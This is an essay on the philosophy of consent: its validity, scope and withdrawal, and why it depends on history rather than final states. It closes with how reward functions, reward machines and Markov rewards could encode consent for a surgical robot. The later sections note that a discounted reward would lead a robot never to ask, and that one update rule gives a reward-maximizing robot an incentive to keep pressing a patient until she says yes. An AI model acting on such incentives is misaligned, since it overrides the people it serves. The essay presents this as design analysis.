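# Consent as a history-dependent value, and AI systems that can shape it

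## What consent is and what makes it valid

Consent is an act or decision by which a person gives another permission to do what would otherwise wrong them. It can make the difference between a permissible act and a wrong even when the movements and the result are exactly the same. Without consent, a surgeon's incision would be battery, taking wine from someone's cellar would be theft, and entering their home would be trespass. Rees and Ichikawa, in *The limits of consent*, add the example of a tattooist, who would be committing a serious assault if the customer had not asked for the tattoo.

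Consent is central to sexual ethics and medical ethics. Philosophers argue over when consent creates a permission, what a person has to do or think to give it, and what determines which actions it permits (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*).

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of a man who is late for a flight and asks a friend to lend him her car. The friend is the consent-giver, the person whose permission the other needs, and the man is the consent-seeker. She has a claim against him, a right that he not take the car, and he has a matching duty to her. When she says yes, she waives the claim and his duty ends. She is using what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change duties and permissions by an act meant to change them. Promising is another such power. Philosophers disagree about why anyone has these powers.

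The owner's consent removes one objection to taking her car, that doing so wrongs her by crossing her claim. As Renzo points out, taking it could still be wrong all things considered, if the trip is trivial and her family has to manage without a car for days. An act can also be permissible without consent. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, notes that someone may take another person's mug without asking if a life depends on it.

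### Wanting, liking, promising and other neighbours

People most easily confuse consent with wanting. Renzo imagines a device that reads desires without error. A man who learns from it that his friend wants to kiss him is free to sit closer or leave the room, but he does not yet have permission to kiss her. She can always decide not to authorize what she desires, perhaps because she is married or leaving town on Friday.

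Permission without desire is just as common. In Bolinger's example, a host lets someone he dislikes come to his party. The host would rather the man stayed at home, but the man is not trespassing. In Renzo's example, a car owner may not care whether anyone drives her car. She may say yes for the sake of the friendship, and her friend then has permission to drive the car even if he never does.

Consenting to something is different from liking how it turns out. If a neighbour lets herself in while a tenant is out and paints the kitchen, she has entered without permission even if the tenant loves the colour. An operation that a patient agreed to is not battery, however much she hates it.

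To acquiesce, in the ordinary sense, is to stop resisting, which people do for many reasons, including fear and tiredness. Usage varies, however, and Keiser (2022) reports in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that Peter Westen defines consent itself as a state of mind of acquiescence.

Keiser observes that a promise puts its maker under a duty, whereas consent releases its recipient from one. A patient who consents on Monday to surgery on Friday is not obliged to go through with it. The word "agreement" can cover both promising and consenting, so *The Scope of Consent* separates it from permission. For example, a man can agree to cut his neighbour's grass without permitting the neighbour to cut his.

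Authorizing an agent grants more than a permission, because the agent can then give permission to others. A homeowner who lets a plumber in has permitted one person to do one job, and the plumber cannot let in anyone else. If she appoints a letting agent, the agent can admit other people in her name.

### What giving consent consists in

On the mental-state view, a person consents by making up her mind. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) describes consent as waiving one's objection to an act, and treats a nod or a signature as evidence of this. On the communication view, a person consents by behaving in a way that conveys permission, whatever her state of mind. A third view requires both the attitude and its expression. These views differ on whether a person has consented when her behaviour doesn't match her state of mind.

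*Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) describes Sid and Sara, who are inexperienced, willing to have sex, and too shy to tell each other so. Sid assumes that Sara would refuse if she were unwilling, and they have sex. Sara consented on the mental-state view, but not on the communication view or the combined view. Dougherty thinks consent needs outward behaviour, so he accepts that Sid acted impermissibly. He makes this easier to accept by separating whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. On his account, sex that nobody has outwardly permitted is wrong, but sex against a person's will is much worse, and the criminal law could punish the two differently or not punish Sid at all.

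Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) reach the opposite verdict about silent willingness in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. They accept that promises require communication but deny that consent does. If a man in Sid's position believed there was a real risk that his partner was unwilling, they would call him culpable but would not say he had wronged her.

Renzo also counts a silent decision as consent, but as defective consent. In his example, a parent watches through a security camera as an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent cannot reach him and, not wanting him to become a thief, silently waives the claim to the money. The consent is defective because the son was not responding to it, so he may still owe an apology. For Renzo, full consent also requires the person seeking it to pick up signs of the giver's decision and act on them. He concedes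 that people will disagree about the case.

A person can also signal consent without deciding to give it. Suppose a woman scrolling on her phone accidentally touches a button marked "Allow", and an app starts copying her contacts. She has decided nothing, so on the mental-state view and the combined view she has not consented, even if the company had every reason to think she had. She has consented on a pure communication view, which few people hold, according to Keiser. Bolinger comes close to defending half of that view by arguing that clear communication is ordinarily enough for consent, whether or not it is intended. She leaves open whether a silent decision might also be enough.

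Bolinger's examples are fairly persuasive. An owner who absent-mindedly tells a flatmate to help himself to the car cannot complain when the flatmate takes it. Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand, has placed a bid unless the auctioneer can see that she does not know the rules. For Bolinger, such behaviour counts as consent only if it is public knowledge in the community that it signals consent, and if people who do not consent can avoid it without undue burden. The person seeking consent must also heed any evidence that the signal was a mistake, and look for a clearer one when an error would be serious and would mostly harm the person giving it. Tapping a button that jumps under a moving thumb would presumably fail the avoidance condition. Tapping a stationary, clearly labelled button might meet the conditions, at least when little is at stake, and the woman would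 then have consented until she cancelled.

Bolinger argues against treating consent as a mental state with the example of a surgeon, Beth, whose patient Arnold wants an elective operation. Beth will not risk wronging him. If consent is a state of Arnold's mind, no form he signs can assure her that she has it, so she may reasonably decline, and Arnold goes without his operation. A defender of the mental-state view can say that the signed form at least protects Beth from blame. Bolinger thinks this is too little, since Beth also wants to avoid wronging Arnold. Bolinger still requires the signal of consent to come from the person giving it. If a nurse hands the surgeon a form that the patient never signed, Bolinger holds that the surgeon is blameless but the patient has been wronged and is owed compensation.

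Keiser's position seems the most promising of these, because it explains why each side has convincing cases. She distinguishes acting against a person's will from running an unjustified risk of doing so, and counts both as wrongs. The person's willingness rules out the first wrong, and a clear signal rules out the second. Two near-strangers on a date need the signal, since neither can read the other well. Mona does not need it when she wakes her long-term partner Lisa with a kiss, because their years together make the risk small and Lisa is in fact willing. The combined view implies that Mona acts wrongly, which counts against it. In the phone case, Keiser's distinction implies that a company with a well-designed button would not be reckless but might still have acted against the woman's will. A drawback of her position is that "consent" names two things, and Keiser admits that, other things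 equal, a unified theory would be preferable.

### When a yes is valid

Consent is valid when it succeeds in giving permission. Most accounts require that the person has the capacity to decide, is informed, and agrees voluntarily. Invalid consent gives no permission, but it can still be consent to something specific. *The Scope of Consent* compares it to a forged theatre ticket, which can be for *The Phantom of the Opera* rather than *Chicago* but doesn't entitle anyone to a seat.

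Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. Reputable tattoo shops turn away drunk customers, and Rees and Ichikawa think the shops are right to do so, since a person who is blackout drunk is not in a position to exercise agency. Capacity can vary from one decision to another. Someone with dementia may be able to decide whether to let a neighbour in but not whether to have major surgery.

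The information condition requires the person giving consent to understand enough about what she is permitting, but how much is enough is contested. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets a low standard, requiring only that she understand that she is consenting, how to exercise her right to give or refuse consent, and what the other person is asking her to consent to.

Consent is valid only if it is voluntary, so agreement obtained by coercion doesn't count. For example, a man who signs away his motorbike under threat of death has not given anyone permission to take it. On many accounts, subtler pressure also makes consent invalid.

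A. John Simmons gives a longer list in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). He adds that the giver must intend to alter moral relations, which Bolinger denies, and that the content must be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, will not enforce an agreement to become a slave or to commit a crime. The giver also needs the standing to give permission. If one of two joint owners sells their property, the other's later consent to lend it has no effect, even if it is sincere.

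### Scope, conditions and withdrawal

Valid consent leaves the giver's rights in place and makes an exception to them only for certain people and certain acts. Consent to surgery on an ear does not extend to a foot, and permission for one friend to borrow a camera does not extend to another friend. It is harder to tell how long consent lasts. Suppose a woman tells a man he may kiss her, and he rushes out of the room. *The Scope of Consent* considers several possible delays before he returns to kiss her: a quick trip round the block, a forty-minute bike ride, a week's holiday, and twenty years. The permission lapses at some point, but it is not obvious when.

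Whether someone has consented depends largely on what they intended to permit. A woman who takes a stranger in the dark for her partner has not consented to sex with the stranger. But intention can't settle every case, because nobody knows every fact about the act they are permitting. A patient who lets a clinician draw blood has consented even if she doesn't know that the syringe comes from Scotland. That fact wouldn't have changed her answer, but consent can be valid even when an unknown fact would have. Someone who has casual sex with a man who pesters her for weeks afterwards might well have refused had she foreseen it, and *The Scope of Consent* still treats her consent as valid.

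A permission can be broad without being unlimited. People who give samples to a biobank, a store of biological material for research, can permit studies that nobody has yet designed, but that does not permit anyone to sell their data or the police to use it. People can also attach conditions to a permission. If an owner lends her car on condition that it is back by six, the borrower does not have permission to keep it until midnight.

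Withdrawing consent normally affects only what happens afterwards, and Bolinger allows the giver to do this at any time. Renzo explains why withdrawal cannot apply retroactively. If a car's owner could decide on Tuesday that Monday's drive was a theft, no borrower could respect her wishes, however hard he tried. Renzo adds that an owner who no longer wants to lend the car, but deliberately leads the borrower to believe she does, forfeits her claim that he not take it.

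### Final states and histories

Suppose Ana asks to borrow Ben's bicycle, he answers yes or no, and she rides it home either way. The *final state* is how the world is after the act, leaving out how it came about. Here both answers lead to the same final state *s*, with the bicycle in Ana's shed. The *history* is the whole sequence of states and acts that led there, either *h*₁ = (yes, take) or *h*₂ = (no, take). The two histories would normally leave different traces, such as Ben's resentment, but suppose he has forgotten the conversation and no other traces remain. Ana still borrowed the bicycle in *h*₁ and stole it in *h*₂.

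A *utility function* assigns a number to each option or outcome, with higher numbers for those someone prefers. If it depends only on final states, it assigns both cases the same number, U(*s*), and cannot rank the loan above the theft. If it depends on histories, U(*h*₁) can be greater than U(*h*₂). A *history-dependent value* is one that can differ between two histories with the same final state.

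When an AI system spends money, shares files or sends messages for people, it acts on things that they, and often others, have claims to. The same completed task can therefore serve or wrong those people, depending on what they permitted. To distinguish the two, the system must check not only whether the task is finished but also who agreed, to what, and under what conditions.

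## How consent makes an act permissible without changing its result

Philosophers often speak of the "moral magic" of consent, a phrase from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's article *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). Hurd observes that a person can, with a nod, remove a barrier that has long kept others from acting. The barrier is the other people's obligation, which ends because the person decided that it should.

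Before a patient signs a consent form, her surgeon has a duty not to cut her. Once she signs, that duty is gone, though the cut will be just as deep and just as painful. This is puzzling if the duty rests, as it seems to, on the pain and injury that cutting would cause. Any overall benefit from the operation doesn't explain the change either, because it would be the same without a signature. Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, traces the worry to David Hume, who compared promising to transubstantiation and noticed that consent is equally mysterious.

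Most philosophers answer that the power to consent comes with autonomy, roughly the ability to live a life of one's own choosing. Healey discusses Seana Shiffrin's version, which holds that if people could never waive their rights, they could never permissibly share their property or touch each other, and their lives would be much poorer. Healey replies that this shows only that people need some way to waive their rights. It doesn't explain why saying so should waive them, when saying so doesn't change the pain.

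In *The Normative Force of Consent*, Hurd (2024) distinguishes eight accounts of what consent does. On two of them, consent only bars the person who gave it from complaining later about an act that may still be a serious wrong. On the other six, consent removes the obligation not to do the act, as it does in all the accounts that follow.

### Why anyone has this power

In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), David Owens proposes that people have interests in rights and wrongs themselves, as well as in avoiding pain or controlling what happens to them. One of these is the permissive interest, an interest in certain acts wronging us unless we consent to them. As Healey explains the theory, a surgeon who operates without consent can commit two different wrongs. The first is hurting the patient or taking her treatment out of her control. The second is a "bare wronging", which damages no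 ordinary interest. It exists because the patient is better off if the operation counts as a wrong unless she consents, and because people around her recognise it as one. Since the bare wronging depends on her not consenting, her consent can remove it without changing how much the operation hurts.

Suppose a customer asks for a large, ugly tattoo that she will soon regret. On Owens's theory, her consent, however foolish, removes the bare wronging. Whether the tattooist also wrongs her by hurting her depends instead on whether she has chosen the tattoo, in the sense of intending to have it.

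Healey doubts that bare wrongings would matter to anyone. Suppose a community came to think it seriously wrong to look at a certain constellation without one particular woman's consent, and some stargazers secretly met to look at it. She would have no reason to mind. Owens can reply that nobody has a permissive interest in who looks at the stars. But we can find out where people have permissive interests only by asking where consent already seems to matter, so the interest explains very little. The objection is serious because Owens makes it clear how words could remove a wrong, but only by separating the wrong from what makes people care about surgery or sex.

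Healey's own theory starts from those ordinary interests. People have an interest in controlling the central parts of their lives and in being able to see that others take that control seriously. A surgeon who weighs for herself whether a patient would benefit from an unwanted operation does not take it seriously. Rights that settle the matter in advance serve both interests. Consent then lets people do valuable things together, such as having sex or performing surgery, while each still recognises the other's control. On this theory, the tattoo customer's unwise consent counts because the power to consent is meant to give her control, and she would lack that control if her consent counted only when she chose well.

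### What changes for the person who receives consent

Consent also has to affect what the other person has reason to do. Dempsey (2013), in *Victimless Conduct and the Volenti Maxim*, describes consent as an exclusionary permission, which is a permission to disregard certain reasons. If a boxer agrees to take a punch, his opponent may disregard the pain it will cause him. The consent makes the punch permissible only if the opponent uses this permission. Dempsey therefore thinks consent fails when the person acting is insensitive to it or acts for sadistic reasons. On this account, the tattooist may ignore his customer's pain and future regret, though he is free to consider them. If he goes ahead because he enjoys hurting people, he wrongs her despite her consent.

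A difficulty for Dempsey is that reasons based on a person's well-being don't determine whether her consent is needed. Someone who buys the last two cinema seats may badly disappoint the next person in the queue, but he doesn't need her consent. Someone who borrows a neighbour's car while she is on holiday, and returns it undamaged with a full tank, may do her no harm, but he does need her consent. The difference is that the neighbour has a claim to the car, while the woman in the queue has no claim to the seats.

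Healey explains consent by how claims affect reasons. A patient's claim gives the surgeon a reason not to operate. It also bars the surgeon from deciding the matter by weighing the patient's interests herself, and it excludes some considerations in favor of operating, such as the patient's being a perfect test case for a new technique. Joseph Raz calls a reason that excludes other considerations in this way a "protected reason". When the patient consents, she cancels the surgeon's duty not to operate and lifts these restrictions. The surgeon may then act on the benefits of operating, and she must weigh the costs directly.

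The two accounts differ over the unwise tattoo. On Dempsey's account, the customer's consent lets the tattooist disregard her regret. On the other account, consent cancels a protected reason, so the tattooist doesn't wrong her by going ahead, but her regret still counts against doing so, perhaps enough that he should decline. The second verdict is more plausible, because a tattooist who sees that a customer is making a terrible mistake has a reason to tell her so, even after she has agreed.

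Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, asks how consent changes someone's reasons, and borrows a distinction from David Enoch between two ways of giving a reason. A walker who tells another that the rain has stopped gives him a reason to put his umbrella down only by drawing his attention to a fact. When a colonel orders an attack, the soldiers acquire a reason because they recognise that the colonel intends to give them one. Manson calls this second kind of change "robust", and he thinks consent works in the same way, like an officer cancelling an earlier order. The person consenting intends to change the other person's reasons by getting him to recognise that intention. Manson contrasts this with a surgeon who treats a patient's consent as advice, thanking her for her signed form and promising to bear it in mind when deciding whether treating her is permissible.

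Manson thinks the power is discretionary. People may use it on a whim, from cruel or selfish motives, or against their own interests, so the tattoo customer's yes gives permission like any other. He extends this to insincere consent. A woman who believes her vintage motorbike is broken tells her boss to take it for a ride, purely to win favour. The bike works, and the boss rides off on it. The woman never really gave up her objection, but Manson thinks the boss has not wronged her. He leaves open why people have this authority, so his account could be combined with either Owens's or Healey's.

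### The argument from identical final states

All these accounts put the source of the permission in something that happens before the act. The case for doing so goes back to Ana, who rides Ben's bicycle home after he has said either yes or no. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two histories can share a final state, as the loan and the theft do.
2. In one history Ana's act wrongs Ben, and in the other it does not.
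3. If a fact about the final state alone explained whether an act wrongs someone, then any two histories with the same final state would get the same verdict.
4. So no fact about the final state alone explains the difference.

The third premise is a matter of logic. A verdict that depends only on the final state cannot distinguish the loan from the theft, just as a utility function that depends only on the final state cannot rank one above the other. The two histories differ only in Ben's answer, so his answer must make the difference. This leaves open whether a utility function could represent that difference.

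The argument concerns only whether Ana has wronged Ben. The final state may still largely determine how well things have turned out for everyone.

Ana owes Ben an apology in one of the final states, but only because of what she did earlier. Someone who counts this as a difference between the final states is really counting a difference between their histories.

A more natural objection is that real violations have detectable effects. People who find out that someone has taken their things or entered their home feel violated and stop trusting others. If the wrong consisted in these effects, a measure of the final state alone could detect it. The first premise would then hold only in artificial cases without such effects, where there would be no wrong either.

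Healey tests this objection with an example from Arthur Ripstein. While a homeowner is on holiday, a man sneaks into her house and takes a short nap. He damages nothing and she never finds out. In another example, from David Archard, someone takes a swab from the mouth of a deep sleeper, who is unharmed and never learns of it. Neither victim ends up worse off than if they had consented, but most people think both have a complaint. John Gardner and Stephen Shute discuss a rape that causes its victim no harm, which most people would still consider a serious wrong.

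The risk of upsetting the owner probably doesn't explain why the nap is wrong. Healey doubts that anyone's judgment would change if the man knew her travel plans and could be sure she would not return. Such cases may be rare, but a theory of why consent matters should give the right answer in them too. A defender of the objection could also argue that the nap damages a hidden interest, such as the owner's interest in keeping out people she has not let in. But whether the nap damages that interest depends on whether she let him in, which is again a fact about the history.

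In the napping case, the two final states are not yet the same, because the man remembers what he did and a guest with permission would remember something different. He could later forget the whole afternoon, though, and it would be very odd if that meant he had never wronged her. Some physical trace will presumably always remain, perhaps in the dust on the floor, but a trace that matters to nobody can't make the nap wrong. So the first premise only needs final states that are alike in every way anyone could care about.

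### Consent as evidence of what people want

The history might matter only as evidence, since a yes usually shows that someone wants a thing or would benefit from it. Ana's ride would then be acceptable because lending the bicycle suited Ben, and his answer would be how she knew. We can test this idea by looking for cases in which the evidence suggests that someone wants a thing or would benefit from it but they haven't consented, or the reverse.

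Manson describes a woman who wants a suitor to kiss her hand. He asks, but she notices that a much richer admirer is watching, so she says no aloud, planning to tell the suitor the truth later. He kisses her hand anyway. Manson thinks he has wronged her, even though he gave her what she wanted. Someone who regards consent as a state of mind could disagree, saying that she had already waived her objection and that the suitor is to blame only for ignoring her spoken refusal.

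That reply does not apply to Healey's example of Cassie, who needs surgery to survive but refuses it because of her religious convictions. She secretly hopes the doctors will overrule her, because she wants to live but believes she has a duty not to permit the operation. She has not waived her objection even in her own mind. If the doctors operate, she gets everything she wants, including not having authorised the operation. The doctors would not have wronged her if consent were only a sign of preference. Healey thinks they have wronged her, even if saving her life justified operating.

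Consent is also distinct from welfare. Healey imagines someone ill at home while a friend describes the symptoms to a doctor over the phone. The doctor correctly identifies the illness, and the friend has the right injection to hand. The patient doesn't know what is wrong, so his opinion adds nothing to what the friend knows about his interests, but the friend still has to ask him before giving the injection. Victor Tadros, by contrast, imagines a man who can save a child from a fire only if a bystander pushes him on a shopping trolley into the building, where a revolving saw will cut off his arm. He asks the bystander to push. Losing the arm is bad for him on balance, but his consent makes the push permissible.

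Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, denies that valid consent ever departs from what is best. He also uses the example of a customer who agrees to an ugly, painful and permanent tattoo, this time on the face. If she doesn't realise that the reasons against it are decisive, she lacks relevant information. If she does realise this and goes ahead, she is weak-willed and not competent to decide. Her consent is invalid in both cases. Valid consent would then always match the reasons that already existed, and would never change anything.

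Hurtig's standard of competence is far too high. Healey points out that someone who gives in to another beer or slice of cake is still making a choice that is his to make, and that others would wrong him by interfering. By Hurtig's standard, a barber who gave a customer the terrible haircut she insisted on would be touching her without permission. Hurtig also assumes, for simplicity, that the reasons for and against an act are never exactly balanced. But they often seem balanced in ordinary life, as when a traveller asks whether he may take the next seat, and then a yes or no can settle the matter.

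Hurtig has a second argument, about a patient who refuses a blood transfusion because he believes God disapproves. If the patient has no good reason to refuse, Hurtig doubts that his refusal could create one. If he has a good reason, it already counts against the transfusion and his refusal adds nothing. At most, Hurtig thinks, a refusal may be evidence that such a reason exists. But someone's reason for using a power is different from the reason that using it creates. A colonel may choose between two equally good plans by tossing a coin, and the soldiers still have a new reason to follow the one he orders. Hurtig's argument would therefore count against orders and promises as well as consent, which is a strong reason to doubt it.

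### Consent as a useful rule

The best reply for a welfarist, someone who thinks that only people's welfare ultimately matters, is to defend the general practice of requiring consent and drop the claim that each act of consent reflects what is good for the person. People usually know their own interests better than others do, and outsiders find it hard to tell when they don't. Making decisions, including bad ones, also teaches people to decide better. Hurtig adds that people are selfish, ignorant and prone to moral error, so institutions that require consent may protect everyone better than any workable alternative. A welfarist can then condemn the man who naps in a stranger's house, because people would be worse off in a society where anyone entered others' homes whenever they felt sure of doing no harm.

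Healey has two objections to theories that value the rules of consent only for their benefits. First, it is an open empirical question whether the rules we now accept are the ones that best promote welfare. Patients might do better overall if doctors could treat them without asking, and adults might do better if nobody could validly agree to a cage fight. If research showed this, most people would not conclude that patients' consent had stopped mattering. Second, when a doctor is sure that breaking the rule this once would help the patient, it is hard to explain on such a theory why breaking it wrongs the patient.

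A welfarist can accept both points and treat consent as a rule of thumb, a position Healey grants is coherent. It explains why a society should teach and enforce respect for consent, and perhaps why people feel so strongly about it. But it can't account for the homeowner's own complaint. On this view, the napper endangered a useful practice and did nothing to her in particular. That seems wrong, though the judgment that he wronged her is an intuition, and a determined welfarist may give it up. Even then, the welfarist would be recommending a rule about what people said before the act, so anyone who followed it would have to look at the history as well as the result.

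### Limits of the power

Consent waives only the giver's own claims. Two surgeons who agree to have sex do not wrong each other, but if they are due in the operating theatre at the time, they wrong the patient waiting there. A person may also have several claims and waive only one. If a patient agrees to either of two procedures, and the surgeon performs the one she believes is worse for him, she has his permission to operate but has still failed in her duty of care.

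Some claims may be inalienable, meaning their holder can't waive them. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, calls such limits on consent substantive because they depend on what the person is agreeing to. He asks whether anyone can validly consent to torture or death, and recalls the German trial in 2003 and 2004 of Armin Meiwes, who ate a willing victim. Hurtig takes it as generally agreed that nobody can validly consent to being killed for a trivial reason.

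The usual, paternalist explanation for such limits is that they protect people from decisions that would almost never do them good. Hyams thinks this explanation works well for torture and for people who are too young or too confused to decide. It works badly for coercion. A man who hands over his bicycle at gunpoint is doing the best thing he can, but his consent is still invalid.

Hyams explains why this kind of consent is invalid using two principles about violations of rights, which also cover threats to violate them. The no-gain principle is that the violator should not gain from the violation, and the no-loss principle is that the victim should not lose by it. When people consent, they give up rights and someone else gains permissions. If a violation brings about the consent, the two principles require us to cancel those gains and losses, and the simplest way is to treat the consent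 as having no effect. The bicycle therefore still belongs to its owner, even though the gunman has it.

Either principle is enough to make consent ineffective. Suppose Alan threatens to punch Betty if she offers Charlie more than £2 for his hammock, and Alan then buys it for £3. Nobody has threatened Charlie, but Alan has gained through his threat to Betty, so Hyams would treat Charlie's consent as ineffective.

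The principles can't apply to all consent that has a violation among its causes. Hyams imagines a man who comes home shaken after an attack in the street. His partner comforts him, and they have sex, which neither of them would otherwise have wanted that evening. The attack plainly doesn't invalidate their consent. Hyams suggests that a violation brings consent about only if it makes the consent involuntary, for example by leaving the person no reasonable alternative. He also concedes that we could cancel the gunman's gain by counting the consent as valid and then requiring the gunman to return the bicycle or pay for it. He rejects this as roundabout and at odds with the common view that coerced consent has no effect. The principles fit that view well, but they can't establish it without relying on intuition.

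If Hyams is right, more of the past matters than whether someone said yes. Suppose a man at the bottom of a deep hole agrees to pay £1 million for a rope. If the person holding the rope pushed him in, the man owes nothing. If he fell in by accident, nobody has violated his rights, and Hyams's principles give no ground for releasing him from the agreement, although he is just as desperate and the price is the same. Some philosophers think that lacking an acceptable alternative invalidates his consent even then, but they need a different argument to show it.

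## Whether a utility function can represent consent

Only a utility function that depends on histories can distinguish Ana's loan from her theft. Anyone building a machine that acts on people therefore needs to know how much of the history the function must include, and whether any choice of numbers gives the right results.

### A robot that cuts with or without asking

Suppose a surgical robot meets a patient who needs a cyst removed. The robot can ask, hear yes and cut, which gives the history *h*₁ = (ask, yes, cut). It can also cut without asking, which gives *h*₂ = (cut). The operation goes equally well either way, and a sedative wipes out the patient's memory of the day. Both histories end in the same state *s*, with the cyst gone and a small scar in its place, but the patient consented only in *h*₁.

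If removing the cyst is worth 10, a utility function of final states assigns U(*s*) = 10 to both the history in which the robot asks first and the one in which it cuts at once. But designers of learning systems usually discount later rewards so that a system prefers to finish sooner. If each extra step reduces the value by a tenth, cutting at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 9, so a robot that maximizes the discounted value will never ask.

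A function of histories can give *h*₁ a score of 10 and *h*₂ a score of −90, which is the benefit of 10 minus a penalty of 100 for cutting without consent. Leaving the patient alone scores 0. But the robot then has to keep track of its history, which grows with every step.

### Adding a consent record

The only fact about the past that the robot needs to score a cut is whether the patient's permission is in force. A consent record can store this as one of four values. The table gives a simple rule for updating the record and shows the score for cutting at each value.

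| Record now | Record after a yes | Record after a no | Score for cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Granted | Refused | −90 |
| Granted | Granted | Withdrawn | 10 |
| Refused | Granted | Refused | −90 |
| Withdrawn | Granted | Withdrawn | −90 |

The record is a small automaton, which has a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses such automata to define rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In one example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching an office, but only if it has first picked up coffee and has not stepped on any decorations. The robot ends up in the same place with or without the coffee. A labelling function detects events such as picking up the coffee, each event can move the automaton to a new state, and the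 reward depends on that state.

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest action and the states just before and after it. If the state describes only the patient's body, the reward for cutting is not Markov, because the same cut can earn 10 or −90. It becomes Markov once the state also includes the consent record. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a system that tracks this combined state faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard methods apply.

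The function still depends on the past, even though the score now depends only on the state, because the state includes a record that summarizes the history. Using the record reduces how much of the history must be stored, but it doesn't support the final-state view.

A reward machine can distinguish histories only by a finite set of patterns, such as "a yes, with no withdrawal since". With a few extra internal states, it could enforce a rule of no more than three requests. But no finite number of states would let it check whether a patient has said yes more often than no, because that requires counting without limit, which few rules about consent need.

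A bigger difficulty is that the automaton only stores the labelling function's output. Something else has to determine whether the patient's answer was a yes, whether it covered this operation, and whether she was informed, competent and free to refuse. The "yes" at the top of the table stands for all these conditions of valid consent. The table also contains moral decisions. For example, it lets a later yes replace a refusal, which gives a reward-maximizing robot an incentive to keep pressing the patient until she changes her answer.

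### What a Markov reward can't express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task and can instruct him only through rewards. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing an action in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They prove that, for each kind of task, in some environments no Markov reward expresses what Alice wants.

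In one of their examples, a robot on a grid may pick any of four directions but should always move in the one it picks. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. In another example, Bob has two actions and should take a different one in each of two states. If both ways of doing this are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal.

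The surgical robot example allows a short proof of the same kind. Suppose the state describes only the patient's body, which saying yes doesn't change. Let *r* be the reward for cutting in the last step and *w* the reward for waiting. Rewards from earlier steps are the same whichever action the robot takes, so they cancel out. Cutting should have the higher total reward if the patient has said yes, which requires *r* > *w*, and waiting should have the higher total otherwise, which requires *w* > *r*. No two numbers satisfy both conditions. If the state also includes the consent record, *r* can depend on whether the record is "granted", and the contradiction disappears.

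The theorem is therefore about rewards over a given description of the world. Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment and a reward that cannot depend on history. Within those limits, inexpressible tasks are common. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, so a designer can check whether a state leaves out something the task needs.

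Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the problem from the side of preferences. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. They ask what preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories, must be like for this to be true. Their first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory:

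- *Completeness*: any two gambles can be compared.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences satisfy all four, a utility function *u* over histories represents them. The reward for a step is then the change in utility it brings, *u*(history with the step) − *u*(history without it). If the robot's utility is 0 before it cuts, the reward for cutting is 10 − 0 = 10 after a yes and −90 − 0 = −90 otherwise.

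This reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which requires that adding a step *t* before any history *h* gives *u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), where γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference between two continuations but never reverse it. Consent routinely reverses such preferences. Leaving the patient alone is better than cutting her until she says yes, and then cutting is better. A preference for consent can satisfy the first four axioms, but it violates the fifth unless the robot's observations include something like the consent record, which makes a permitted cut a different step from a forbidden one.

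### Recasting the rule as a ranking of outcomes

Moral philosophers have a parallel project called consequentializing, which recasts a moral rule as a ranking of outcomes, so that anyone who chooses the best outcome obeys the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the act itself. Removing a cyst with permission therefore has a different outcome from removing it without permission, even if the final state is the same.

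The simplest way to consequentialize a moral theory is to rank the outcome of every act it permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. Philosophers use such rankings for different purposes. The economist Amartya Sen wanted to keep the attractive idea that people may always bring about the best outcome, while rejecting the utilitarian view that rights may be violated for a slightly larger total of happiness. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, has a similar aim. James Dreier argues that a moral theory and its consequentialized version are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory only as a tool, because numbers let him apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain. The designer of a surgical robot would usually use a ranking for the same reason as Lazar.

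Suppose five other robots are each about to cut a patient without consent, and our robot can stop them only by cutting a sixth patient without consent. If every violation scores −100 no matter who commits it, cutting leads to −100 and refraining leads to −500, so the robot should cut. Most people think cutting would be wrong. The sixth patient has not given permission, and what other robots are about to do to other people doesn't change that.

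Sen solves this by making the ranking relative to the agent. If our robot scores its own violations at −100 and other robots' violations at −10, cutting leads to −100 and refraining to only −50. Each of the other robots would likewise give its own violations more weight. Dreier thinks such differences make sense, since one parent can appropriately care more about her own child's safety while another cares more about his. For constraints, the usual justification is that agents have a special responsibility for their own actions. If a fleet of robots runs the same software, a designer would have to decide whether one robot's violation counts as another's own.

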